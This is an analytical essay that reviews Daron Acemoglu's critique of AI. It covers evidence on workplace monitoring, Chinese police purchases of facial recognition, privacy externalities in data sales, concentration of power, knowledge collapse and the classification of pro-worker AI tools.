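Monitoring is now common, but surveys define it in different ways. The OECD asked more than 6,000 managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Ninety per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. Not all of these tools use AI, and some are little more than electronic time clocks. The February 2026 paper counts hundreds of workplace surveillance systems that use AI.

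Managers in the OECD survey often thought the tools improved their decisions, but research on workers' performance is less encouraging. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress. This roughly fits the warehouse example, where the cameras change the worker's pay but not their effort. In a written statement to the US Senate, Acemoglu likewise argued that AI surveillance harms workers and produces little productivity growth.

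Some workplaces gain much more from monitoring than the average suggests. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, far more than the drop in theft could explain, apparently because waiters put more effort into selling. Those restaurants had presumably not been getting hard work from everyone before, and monitoring does raise output in such workplaces.

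The evidence on health mostly shows a correlation between monitoring and distress. In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 32 per cent of monitored workers described their mental health as fair or poor, compared with 24 per cent of other workers. Monitoring may not explain the whole gap, since monitored jobs may be more stressful for other reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite undercover reporting that warehouse workers skipped toilet breaks to keep their jobs. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Digital Surveillance* (2025), found that sensors can warn people about health dangers, but that systems that push people to work faster can increase the risk of injury.

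The critics have good evidence that surveillance is often unpleasant and seldom raises productivity much. There is much less direct evidence for their central claim, that it lowers wages. To test that claim, researchers would need to track pay in similar workplaces before and after some of them installed monitoring software.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A government may watch its citizens to catch thieves, manage traffic or prevent protests, rather than to save on wages. The most detailed evidence on preventing protests comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI strengthens an autocratic government and whether that government's spending in turn strengthens the AI industry. Martin Beraja was then at MIT but does not belong to the group of economists behind the critique.

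The study combined three kinds of records. News reports yielded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Nearly three million government contracts included 28,023 purchases by public security agencies from AI firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province bought a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. Software registrations showed what the country's 7,837 facial-recognition firms were producing.

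Local public security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, facial recognition purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A troubled city might have been buying more software anyway, so the economists used the weather to isolate unrest that had nothing to do with police budgets. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, particularly on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest, and the economists looked only at the unrest these combinations predicted. The effect of this unrest on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

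They used the weather again to test whether the software reduced protests. If certain weather led to eight extra protests in a city with an average amount of police AI, the same weather would lead to about six in a city with one standard deviation more. Where police had also bought cameras, the number of extra protests fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from modern local government in general. Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

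Two years after winning its first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Suppliers also became three times as likely to start exporting, and the economists found no sign that firms without contracts were harmed. Government contracts bring in money and can also give a firm access to large amounts of police data, which it can use to develop other products.

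The link between unrest and purchases is the best supported of these findings. The effect on protests is less certain, because cities chose how much AI to buy, and heavy buyers may have differed in ways the data do not record. The estimate is also only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues inferred a political motive from the timing of a contract and counted software products without being able to judge each one's importance. They don't suggest that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI.

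In China, spending on surveillance seems to have led suppliers to develop commercially useful software, whereas in the warehouse it produced nothing. The objection to the Chinese kind of surveillance therefore has to be political, since an economist who looked only at innovation might recommend more of it. The Chinese case is also an example of the market-size effect from the theory of directed technical change, with a government that fears protest as the large customer.

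### Selling the technology abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied international trade in surveillance AI. They started with a list of deals from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, searched companies' websites and the news for more, and had people check each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

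Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of political unrest. The economists found no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, or among mature democracies. The purchases coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions.

In raw numbers, strong democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for other countries. They are often richer and buy more technology of every kind. The claim that autocracies favour surveillance AI is based on comparing their purchases of it with their trade in other advanced products. China, however, made more deals per country with autocracies and weak democracies (2.2) than with strong democracies (1.6), even in raw numbers.

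American firms might also avoid disclosing sales to autocrats, which would make China look worse by comparison. Beraja and colleagues found similar results when they excluded the United States. It is harder to tell what effect the technology had in the countries that bought it. A government that has decided to crush its opponents may buy cameras, close newspapers and postpone elections in the same year, even if the cameras did not cause the closures or postponements.

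### When one person's data exposes another

Facial recognition needs large amounts of personal data, which companies have found very easy to get from people. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explained this by the fact that data about one person often reveals facts about others. In 2018, for instance, Californian police identified the Golden State Killer through relatives who had put their DNA profiles on a genealogy website. A common alternative explanation is that people don't much value their privacy.

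Suppose two sisters, Ana and Beth, have genes so alike that a test of either one reveals nearly everything about both. A company would pay up to $10 for information about each of them. Ana values her privacy at $5 and Beth values hers at $30. If their genes had nothing in common, Ana would sell her information and Beth would refuse, which would be the best outcome for everyone.

But when Ana sells, the company learns about Beth too. Beth then has nothing left to protect and might as well sell for a few cents. Once Beth's data is for sale, Ana's adds almost nothing, so Ana can't ask for more than a few cents either. The company gets information worth $20 for nearly nothing, while the sisters lose privacy worth $35, a net loss to society of $15.

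They could agree to hold out, but the company would only have to offer Ana a little over $5 to break the agreement. Beth might pay her sister Ana to refuse, but millions of strangers could not make such an arrangement.

A weaker correlation between the sisters' data still does harm. In the model, if the correlation is 0.8, Ana's data reveals 0.8², or 64 per cent, of what there is to know about Beth. The company buys Ana's data for $5 and learns $16.40 worth of information about the two sisters. It doesn't buy Beth's data, because the rest of her information is worth less to the company than to her. Beth loses privacy worth $19.20 without selling anything or being paid, and the net loss to all three is $7.80.

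The sale can be worthwhile overall. If Beth valued her privacy at $8, the sisters would lose $13 and the company would gain $20, so the data should be sold, even though the sisters would receive almost none of the benefit. The harm arises when people who care little about their own privacy reveal facts about others who care a great deal. Prices are low in both cases, so they are poor evidence of how much people value privacy.

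In the model, competition between companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A separate tax on each person's data could solve it but would be impractical, and a single tax rate on all data sales helps only under some conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a go-between that would remove anything that reveals facts about other people from each person's data before passing it on. This would leave very little to sell when two people are as alike as the sisters Ana and Beth. Anonymizing data instead hides the person who shares it.

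The model counts exposure only as a harm to the person exposed, but exposure can also help people. If Ana's test shows that Beth has a treatable illness, and the treatment is worth $40 to Beth, the $15 loss becomes a $25 gain. Drivers who share their location also help others avoid traffic. For this reason, other economists have argued that people share too little data. Both arguments can be right, but about different kinds of data.

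Something similar can happen at work. The working paper *Labor as Capital* describes how firms can record people doing their jobs and turn their expertise into AI that the firms own. An experienced call-centre agent who agrees to be recorded may reveal most of what the other agents know too. A colleague then gains little by refusing, and has less to bargain with at the next pay review. Unlike the warehouse cameras, these recordings are productive, so the workers' complaint would be about who owns the resulting AI.

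### When monitoring helps the person watched

Cameras in lorry cabs can benefit drivers as well as firms by helping to prevent crashes. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski reported in 2011 that when two American trucking firms combined cameras with coaching, dangerous incidents fell by more than a third at one firm and by about half at the other.

Another kind of monitoring in the same industry worked less well. From late 2017, the US government required most long-distance lorries to carry electronic devices that record driving hours, to keep tired drivers off the road. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021) that drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often, but accidents did not fall and unsafe driving such as speeding increased. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so they may speed to cover the same distance in fewer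 hours.

If the monitoring argument is right, technology can protect workers without giving employers more control over them. A sensor that wakes a drowsy driver and alerts nobody else puts no pressure on pay, because it doesn't help the employer catch slackers. Sending each alert to a manager does help, and so puts pressure on pay. The employer may have good reasons to want the alerts, since a drowsy driver can kill other people, but it could often use them for safety and agree not to use them to set pay.

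Some workers may want their employer to see more of their work. A cleaner with a disability whom managers underestimate could use Empowerment Companion's records to prove that the work was good, and an agent whom a customer falsely accuses of rudeness will be glad of the recording. Workers benefit only if they can obtain these records, which an employer can easily withhold.

The surveillance software described in *AI-tocracy* includes a tool that helps parents find lost children. Police can use much the same system to find protesters. Whether a city should install it depends partly on whether courts, newspapers or elections could stop the police from using it that way.

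## Who decides, and how wealth becomes political power

Courts and voters can restrain the police only if they have power of their own. The critique's fourth premise is that AI, as the industry now builds it, moves income and political power into a few hands and so weakens the people who might restrain those who gain it. The critics and their opponents use "concentrated power" to mean at least four different things.

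### Four kinds of concentration

Market dominance, extreme personal wealth, unusual influence over government, and control over which technologies exist often go together, but each can occur without the others.

Scottish Water, which supplies nearly every home in Scotland, belongs to the public, so nobody gets rich from its profits. It carries out ministers' policies and mostly uses pumps and filters that other companies designed. Markus Persson, who created the video game Minecraft, became a billionaire when Microsoft bought his studio for $2.5 billion in 2014. Since leaving the company, he has had no say over the game and little over politics. Wayne Wheeler, a lawyer for the American Anti-Saloon League, had no great business or fortune, but he helped get the prohibition of alcohol into the US Constitution in 1919. At CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, Tim Berners-Lee worked out how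 web pages would link to one another. CERN gave the software away in 1993, and Berners-Lee neither ran a large company nor held office.

AI companies can compete fiercely and still share control over the technology's direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take customers from one another, but if all of them are trying to build AGI, a customer who dislikes that goal can't escape it by switching between them. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson describe a "vision oligarchy", a small set of technology leaders with similar backgrounds, enthusiasms and blind spots. Breaking up one of the companies might only produce two smaller ones with the same aim.

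The claim that automation adds to the wealth of the rich is fairly secure. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned stock, so most of any money that moves from wages to profits goes to them.

The step from wealth to political influence is less certain. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with what happened to 1,779 proposed policy changes. They found that, after accounting for what people with high incomes wanted, the average citizen's views had almost no effect on the outcome. But in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that high-income and middle-income Americans had agreed on about nine-tenths of those proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the high-income group got its way only slightly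 more often, in 53 per cent of cases.

Polls like these reveal little about billionaires, who are too few to sample. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections and then worked in the new administration. Yet Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025 despite his loud objections.

### Suez, Panama and the power to persuade

Acemoglu and Johnson think rich people get their way more by persuading others than by paying for the decisions they want. In his review of their book, Gans called its account of power and persuasion by far its most interesting contribution.

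The two economists argue that success gives a group wealth and status, which make others listen to its members. Journalists quote them, ministers ask for their advice, and they help decide which options are discussed. They can then present their own vision as the common interest, often because they sincerely believe it is. Investors and governments fund that vision instead of other possibilities. One of their examples is American bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. Officials accepted the bankers' view that new financial products made the system safer, partly because the bankers were so rich and seemed so clever.

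Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, a retired French diplomat with no engineering training. In 1854 he got permission from Egypt's ruler to build a canal at Suez. The British government opposed the plan and some leading engineers doubted it, but de Lesseps sold shares to thousands of small French investors. At first Egypt forced tens of thousands of peasants to dig, mostly by hand. When Egypt stopped supplying these workers, the company's contractors brought in steam dredgers, which did most of the remaining work. The canal opened in 1869, greatly shortened the voyage from Europe to India, and in time made its shareholders a lot of money.

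De Lesseps then wanted a canal through Panama, and he insisted that it be at sea level, without locks, like the one at Suez. But Panama had mountains, a river that flooded violently, yellow fever and malaria. At a congress in Paris in 1879, the engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed damming the river to make a lake and raising ships to it through locks. The delegates backed de Lesseps's plan by 74 votes to 8, although many others abstained or stayed away. His first sale of shares failed. He went on a publicity tour, the company paid newspapers for favourable coverage, and at the end of 1880 more than 100,000 people bought shares.

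De Lesseps expected clever people to invent whatever the Panama canal needed, as they had at Suez, but this time they didn't. Perhaps 22,000 workers died, and about 800,000 investors lost money when the company collapsed in 1889. The United States built a canal with locks and a lake, much as Godin de Lépinay had suggested, and opened it in 1914.

The story fits the theory well. De Lesseps used his status from Suez to decide which plan the experts voted on, and investors then funded it. His sincerity made him more dangerous. But persuasion was not the whole cause, because the Panama company also bribed French legislators to let it raise money through a lottery loan. Investors' trust in him is also not very surprising, since he had made earlier investors rich.

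Bankruptcy stopped the Panama company after about eight years of digging, because its plan was bad for investors as well as workers. Bankruptcy will not stop a plan that makes money for its investors and harms only other people.

### AGI as a guiding vision

Acemoglu and Johnson compare the role of AGI in the AI industry to that of the sea-level canal for de Lesseps. In Porchlight Books' *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, they argue that the industry's founding vision, which they call the "AI illusion", has pushed the industry in an antidemocratic direction as much as the profit motive has.

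A vision affects investment by changing what counts as progress. Two teams might each ask an AI company for $10 million, one for a model that reads 90 per cent of X-rays correctly by itself, the other for a tool that raises a radiologist's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent. Patients would do better with the second, but a company that measures progress towards AGI would probably fund the first, because AGI means a machine that can do the work alone.

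虎嗅's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese website's translation of an essay Acemoglu published in July, gives two reasons for the industry's devotion to automation besides its business models and the market power of large firms. Many people in the industry are ideologically attached to AGI and superhuman machines, and its leaders tend to underestimate human skill. Acemoglu argues that human and artificial intelligence are so different that it is natural to use one to supplement the other. In Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), he described a model of AI in which geniuses design machines that gather all the data and make better decisions for everyone else, and he called it "fundamentally anti-democratic".

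Gans accepts part of this. He points out that someone always has to choose the objective that a model's training rewards, so the preferences of a few people in AI companies reach everyone who uses their products, sometimes without anybody noticing. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic developed a constitution for its models without a public convention, which no democracy has ever done.

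It is harder to show that ideology matters separately from profit. Companies spend so much on office workers' pay that a machine able to do any office job would sell very well. A firm that cared only about money might therefore pursue AGI too. The best evidence for the critics' view would be cases where AI companies gave up profitable tools for workers because those tools did not bring AGI closer, but the critics have offered little evidence of that kind.

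AGI also looks less fanciful than it did when *Power and Progress* came out in 2023, but it could still be the wrong goal. Similarly, even if engineers could have dug a sea-level canal through Panama, the one with locks might have been a better use of the money.

### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the term "countervailing power" in 1952, when he argued that strong unions and large buyers kept big manufacturers in check. In 2023, the union of American film and television writers used such power to limit how studios could use AI, without changing the technology itself. After a 148-day strike, the writers won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI and cannot treat its output as a writer's work.

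Few American workers now have an organisation like that. Union membership in private companies fell from 16.8 per cent of workers in 1983 to about 6 per cent in the mid-2020s. Employers' resistance, unfavourable laws and court decisions, and the loss of factory jobs all contributed to the decline. A car plant brought thousands of people together under one employer, whereas delivery drivers who take instructions from an app may never meet. Dizikes notes that political participation expanded along with the industrial economy in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and the decline of industry may have removed some of the support for it.

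Acemoglu adds a political cause. In his *Conversations with Tyler* interview with Cowen, he said that the post-industrial economy had made the educated elite larger and more powerful, while a change in liberal thinking gave it greater priority. Chicago Booth Review's *Can Liberalism Survive This Kind of Capitalism?* (2026) reports his view that the system abandoned the working class in favour of people with degrees. If he is right, workers lost influence in political parties as well as in the workplace.

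Two articles in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, argue that this account doesn't go far enough. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague". *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), published three weeks later, recommends taking his case for renewing institutions seriously but says he needs a fuller account of class, war and how workers organise.

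The complaint about organisation seems right. Acemoglu told Cowen that an industrial working class no longer exists, and that he counts as working class anyone who lives mainly on a wage or salary. When asked about tenured MIT economists, Acemoglu placed them at the edge of this group. A group that runs from cleaners to professors has no common employer and few common demands, so it's hard to see how it would strike, or for what. Acemoglu supports unions in general, but he also said that pro-worker AI has to start with a change in the aspirations of technology entrepreneurs and companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This follows from his belief in persuasion, but it leaves the main decision with the people whose power he wants to check.

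In the review *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism", 2026), the Chinese scholar Wang Yilin (汪) argues that workers' rights have come from struggle and bargaining power, not from democratic deliberation, and that unequal power would prevent a fair discussion anyway. Wang concludes that Acemoglu's programme is a new utopia, because it can't be achieved under capitalism without revolution. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the history of British workers after 1840 and American workers after 1945, who made large gains without a revolution, though they had to organise to keep them.

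### Democracy against technocracy

In October 2026, in the second of the questions that Gans collected, Acemoglu said that people expect AI to transform jobs, science, politics and nearly everything else. Many of them also want to leave it to a technocracy of experts, perhaps including some regulators. He finds it hard to see how both can be right in a democratic society.

He then listed four arguments for leaving AI to the experts:

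1. Polarisation has put democratic decision-making in danger.
2. AI is so complex that most citizens can't contribute much, even to the question of what they want from it.
3. Competition between AI companies, and perhaps between the United States and China, is enough to push AI in a beneficial direction.
4. Today's AI leaders are enlightened and ethical enough for people to trust them broadly, as long as they compete.

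Acemoglu found much of this unconvincing. He replied to the argument about polarisation by saying that societies can overcome it and that big challenges sometimes bring people together. They sometimes do, but it is risky to count on it. In *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty*, the political scientist Ansell makes the more useful point that polarisation in legislatures depends largely on a country's electoral rules. The United States may therefore be a poor guide to whether other democracies could make sensible decisions about AI.

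Acemoglu discussed complexity more fully in his conversation with Cowen, who suggested that the educated elite mostly know best and that everyone else needs to feel included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu rejected this. He wants to use and respect expertise without creating an insular, overconfident technocracy that is contemptuous of other people. Citizens may not understand how a model works, but they can judge whether they want their employer to watch them through a camera. Experts are better placed to judge whether a particular training method is safe.

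In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts before they decide. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, a very divisive subject there, and recommended a change that voters approved by a two-thirds majority in 2018. But the Irish government had the power to call a referendum and change the law afterwards, whereas nobody would have to obey a world assembly.

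Acemoglu asked in an earlier article, which Gans quotes, whose objectives AI systems should follow. He observed that AI leaders, whose wealth and influence have grown enormously, have rather different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. This objection applies even to leaders who mean well, as de Lesseps did.

AI could also make citizens more powerful. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a good scenario in which people use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements, a task that now takes time and expertise. Page also describes a bad scenario that resembles George Orwell's *1984*.

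Acemoglu's politics are in tension with his economics. Voters are also customers, and a majority might prefer cheaper goods to better jobs in industries where they don't work. Democratic institutions could therefore choose the direction for technology that he opposes. He would then have to accept that result or admit that he cares more about the outcome than about who decides.

### Competition and open models

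In July 2026, Cowen put the argument from competition to Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler. Many large American companies use open-source AI, very often from China, and some people claim it is only nine months behind the best proprietary models. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so anyone can download and run it. Cowen therefore saw an extraordinarily competitive market and expected the gains to go to users, as they had with electricity and antibiotics.

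Acemoglu said he went back and forth on whether the companies that build the large general models will end up with the power. He put the chance that they will not at about 30 per cent, a number he admitted he was making up. One reason they might not is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The profits might then go to chip makers such as Nvidia or to the firms that build applications.

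When Cowen asked why the figure wasn't 95 per cent, Acemoglu replied that investors value OpenAI and Anthropic as if a few winners will take most of the market, and that the American and Chinese governments compete as if one country will. This is evidence of what investors and governments expect, but they may be wrong. Acemoglu also thinks large language models are centralising by design, because the method is to collect all the data and build one model that does everything. He would prefer more models for particular fields, built on high-quality data, and believes China has more of these than the United States.

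Open-weight models are a strong counterexample to the claim that AI must concentrate market share. If a free model is almost as good as an expensive one, nobody can charge much for the expensive one for long. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a few companies control the direction of the technology. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, but someone else chose what to train it for. Developers who copy the leaders nine months later are still following most of the leaders' choices about direction.

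Cheap models may not help workers at all. If a thousand companies each download the same free model and use it to replace ten clerks, 10,000 clerks lose their jobs even though control of AI is widely dispersed. A free model increases employers' power over the clerks, which is the power that matters to them.

Governments can also restrict open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese open models. They called the trend a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). They also wanted the United States to build its own open models, which would preserve some of the competition that Cowen values.

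### Knowledge collapse

The argument that citizens know too little to decide about AI would be stronger if AI gave them less reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers a theory of how that could happen, although it is about decisions in general rather than politics.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor is rewarded almost entirely for treating the patient, so the contribution to general knowledge is a by-product that mainly benefits other people. If AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case and so adds less to general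 knowledge.

The paper measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. From one generation to the next,

new X = 1 ÷ [D + 1 ÷ (X + contributions from learning)],

where D is how much the world changes in the meantime, through new diseases for instance. Suppose D is 0.1, X is 5, and each generation's learning contributes 5. Then new X is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 5 again, and knowledge holds steady. If accurate AI cuts the contribution to 2.5, X falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and eventually to 3.9. It would actually fall further, because people who know less in general get less out of studying a particular case, and so make even less effort.

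More accurate advice can therefore leave everyone worse off. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are right, so its chance of success is one probability multiplied by the other. With invented figures, and ignoring the effort that people save:

| | General knowledge right | Particular case right | Decision succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 60% | 54% |
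| Fairly accurate AI | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Very accurate AI | 50% | 96% | 48% |

At first, the better advice helps more than the lost learning hurts. But as the advice improves, each further improvement helps less and each further loss of general knowledge hurts more, so beyond some level of accuracy the losses exceed the gains.

In the model, general knowledge collapses completely only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. The elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1 per cent, must be above 4. At that level, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would reduce learning by more than a third. General knowledge then has a tipping point below which it dwindles to nothing, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes that collapse certain. Economists' estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are usually below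 1, though learning could be different. With an elasticity below 4 there is no tipping point, but welfare in the model still peaks at a limited level of AI accuracy.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, and that doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning. The best evidence of harm that they cite is from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number of questions had fallen by about a quarter relative to comparable sites, though some of that discussion may have moved to private places.

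They also object that the basic model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, when AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has done so. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In an extension of the model where AI supplies a fixed amount of new general knowledge, accurate advice still discourages learning, but knowledge settles at a low level instead of vanishing. They accept that AI can produce real discoveries where a computer can check the answers, so their warning is more plausible in fields where it can't, such as medicine or management.

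According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the model implies that a government might first suspend AI agents until people had rebuilt their general knowledge, and then permanently cap the accuracy of the agents' advice. In the paper, a regulator caps accuracy by adding random errors to the advice. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this could work, because no company wants to make its own product worse, accuracy is hard to define, and countries could not easily check on one another. The policy would also be hard to justify to a patient who was misdiagnosed because a regulator had made the advice less accurate to keep doctors studying.

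Better ways of sharing what people learn, such as public forums and professional networks, always raise welfare in the model. Training requirements could help too, since the three economists note that professional standards make effort less elastic. A hospital could require junior doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would keep them learning without making the advice worse. An accuracy cap would instead let a regulator withhold good information from citizens because they might learn too little if they had it, which is the kind of technocracy Acemoglu warns against.

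## Pro-worker AI and the policies proposed for it

Acemoglu mostly prefers changing what AI companies build to making their products less accurate. Digital technology has increased inequality over the past 40 years, but Acemoglu (2026) argued in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* that AI could turn out differently if people redirect it from excessive automation towards pro-worker uses. The critique's fifth premise is that policy can bring this about. A government that wanted to try would first need to be able to identify pro-worker AI.

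### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They use "expertise" to mean know-how for particular tasks, such as welding or translating, rather than broad skills such as dexterity. They sort new technologies into five categories.

| Category | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
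|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that reads blood oxygen through a fingertip | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
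| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |

Labour-augmenting technology makes people faster at what they already do. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding assistant worked 56 per cent faster. Whether they would earn more depends on how much extra software customers want. Capital-augmenting technology makes machines better at what they already do, and its effect on pay is just as uncertain.

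Expertise-levelling technology lets people do work that used to require someone more expert. Before the fingertip pulse oximeter, measuring blood oxygen took one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can do it alone. This benefits the technician but makes the other workers' skills less scarce.

A new task has no existing experts who could lose out. It creates demand for know-how that nobody needed before and expands the range of work that people do rather than machines. This tends to raise pay, employment and the labour share, which is why the three economists call only this category unambiguously pro-worker.

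The categories are less tidy than they appear in the table. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping, because studios pay screenwriters for stories, not typing. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson found that automating an occupation's easier tasks tended to raise pay and reduce employment, while automating its harder tasks tended to lower pay and increase employment. So automation lowers the value of expertise mainly when it takes over the expert part of a job.

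New tasks are not always good for workers either. Social media created the job of watching violent videos to decide which to remove, and it is often badly paid. Acemoglu and colleagues would probably classify this job as more work rather than new work, as they do Amazon's warehouse jobs, because most people could learn it quickly. But that would limit "new tasks" to those that pay well, which makes it partly true by definition that new tasks are good for workers.

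### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. To get a federal certificate, they need training or supervised experience and must pass exams. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for these workers.

The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct someone with no special training through each inspection and repair. Its developers hope eventually to replace that person with a robot. Even if they never do, the airline no longer needs to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge, so wages fall.

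The second, the AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant, works with a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs, readings and notes. It suggests tests and procedures, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. With its help, mechanics can take on rarer and harder faults, but novices can also do work that airlines used to give only to experienced mechanics.

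Suppose ten experienced mechanics earn $50 an hour and ten novices earn $30, a total of $800. With the Assistant, all 20 can do the experienced mechanics' work. If pay for that work settles at $42, novices gain $12 an hour, experienced mechanics lose $8, and total pay rises to $840. At $38, total pay falls to $760. The tool raises total pay only if the airline wants enough extra expert work to keep the wage above $40.

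Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this concern "is not frivolous". They describe the Assistant as much closer to pro-worker AI than the Automator is, but with both advantages and drawbacks.

The third tool, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. The space industry is growing and has few such technicians, so the newcomers don't displace anyone. The economists call only this tool of the three unequivocally pro-worker, and they admit that such cases may be relatively rare. Once today's trainees are established, a better version of Liftoff would bring them competitors too. The economists say this worries them less, since most people like free markets in theory and dislike competition in practice. That is a reasonable answer, but it could also be applied to experienced aircraft mechanics' complaint about the Assistant.

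Taxis show how large the effects of levelling can be. With apps such as Uber, drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own a costly permit. According to the economists' figures, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. (They describe this as a rise of around 60 per cent, but it is 170 per cent.) Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. Relative to that average, drivers' combined earnings more than doubled, but someone already driving a taxi in 2000 was probably left worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker.

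### Patent examiners and delivery workers

A patent examiner must check whether anyone has already invented what an applicant describes. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office used to search by keyword and could spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. Since 2021 the office has been adding AI search features. One of them, More Like This, starts from a document the examiner considers relevant and finds others with similar ideas, even if they use different words. By June 2024 almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one of these features.

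Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call this pro-worker. If examiners spend the time they save on deeper comparisons that were previously impractical, their judgement becomes more valuable. If the office only expects each examiner to process more applications, the tool does little more than save labour. The software could have either effect, depending on the targets managers set.

Two decisions in 2025 make the optimistic outcome less likely. In August, President Trump removed collective bargaining rights from the part of the office that examines patents, which weakened examiners' influence over those targets. In October, the office began a pilot in which software searches for earlier inventions before an examiner looks at the application, and sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents. Examiners still make the decision on each application.

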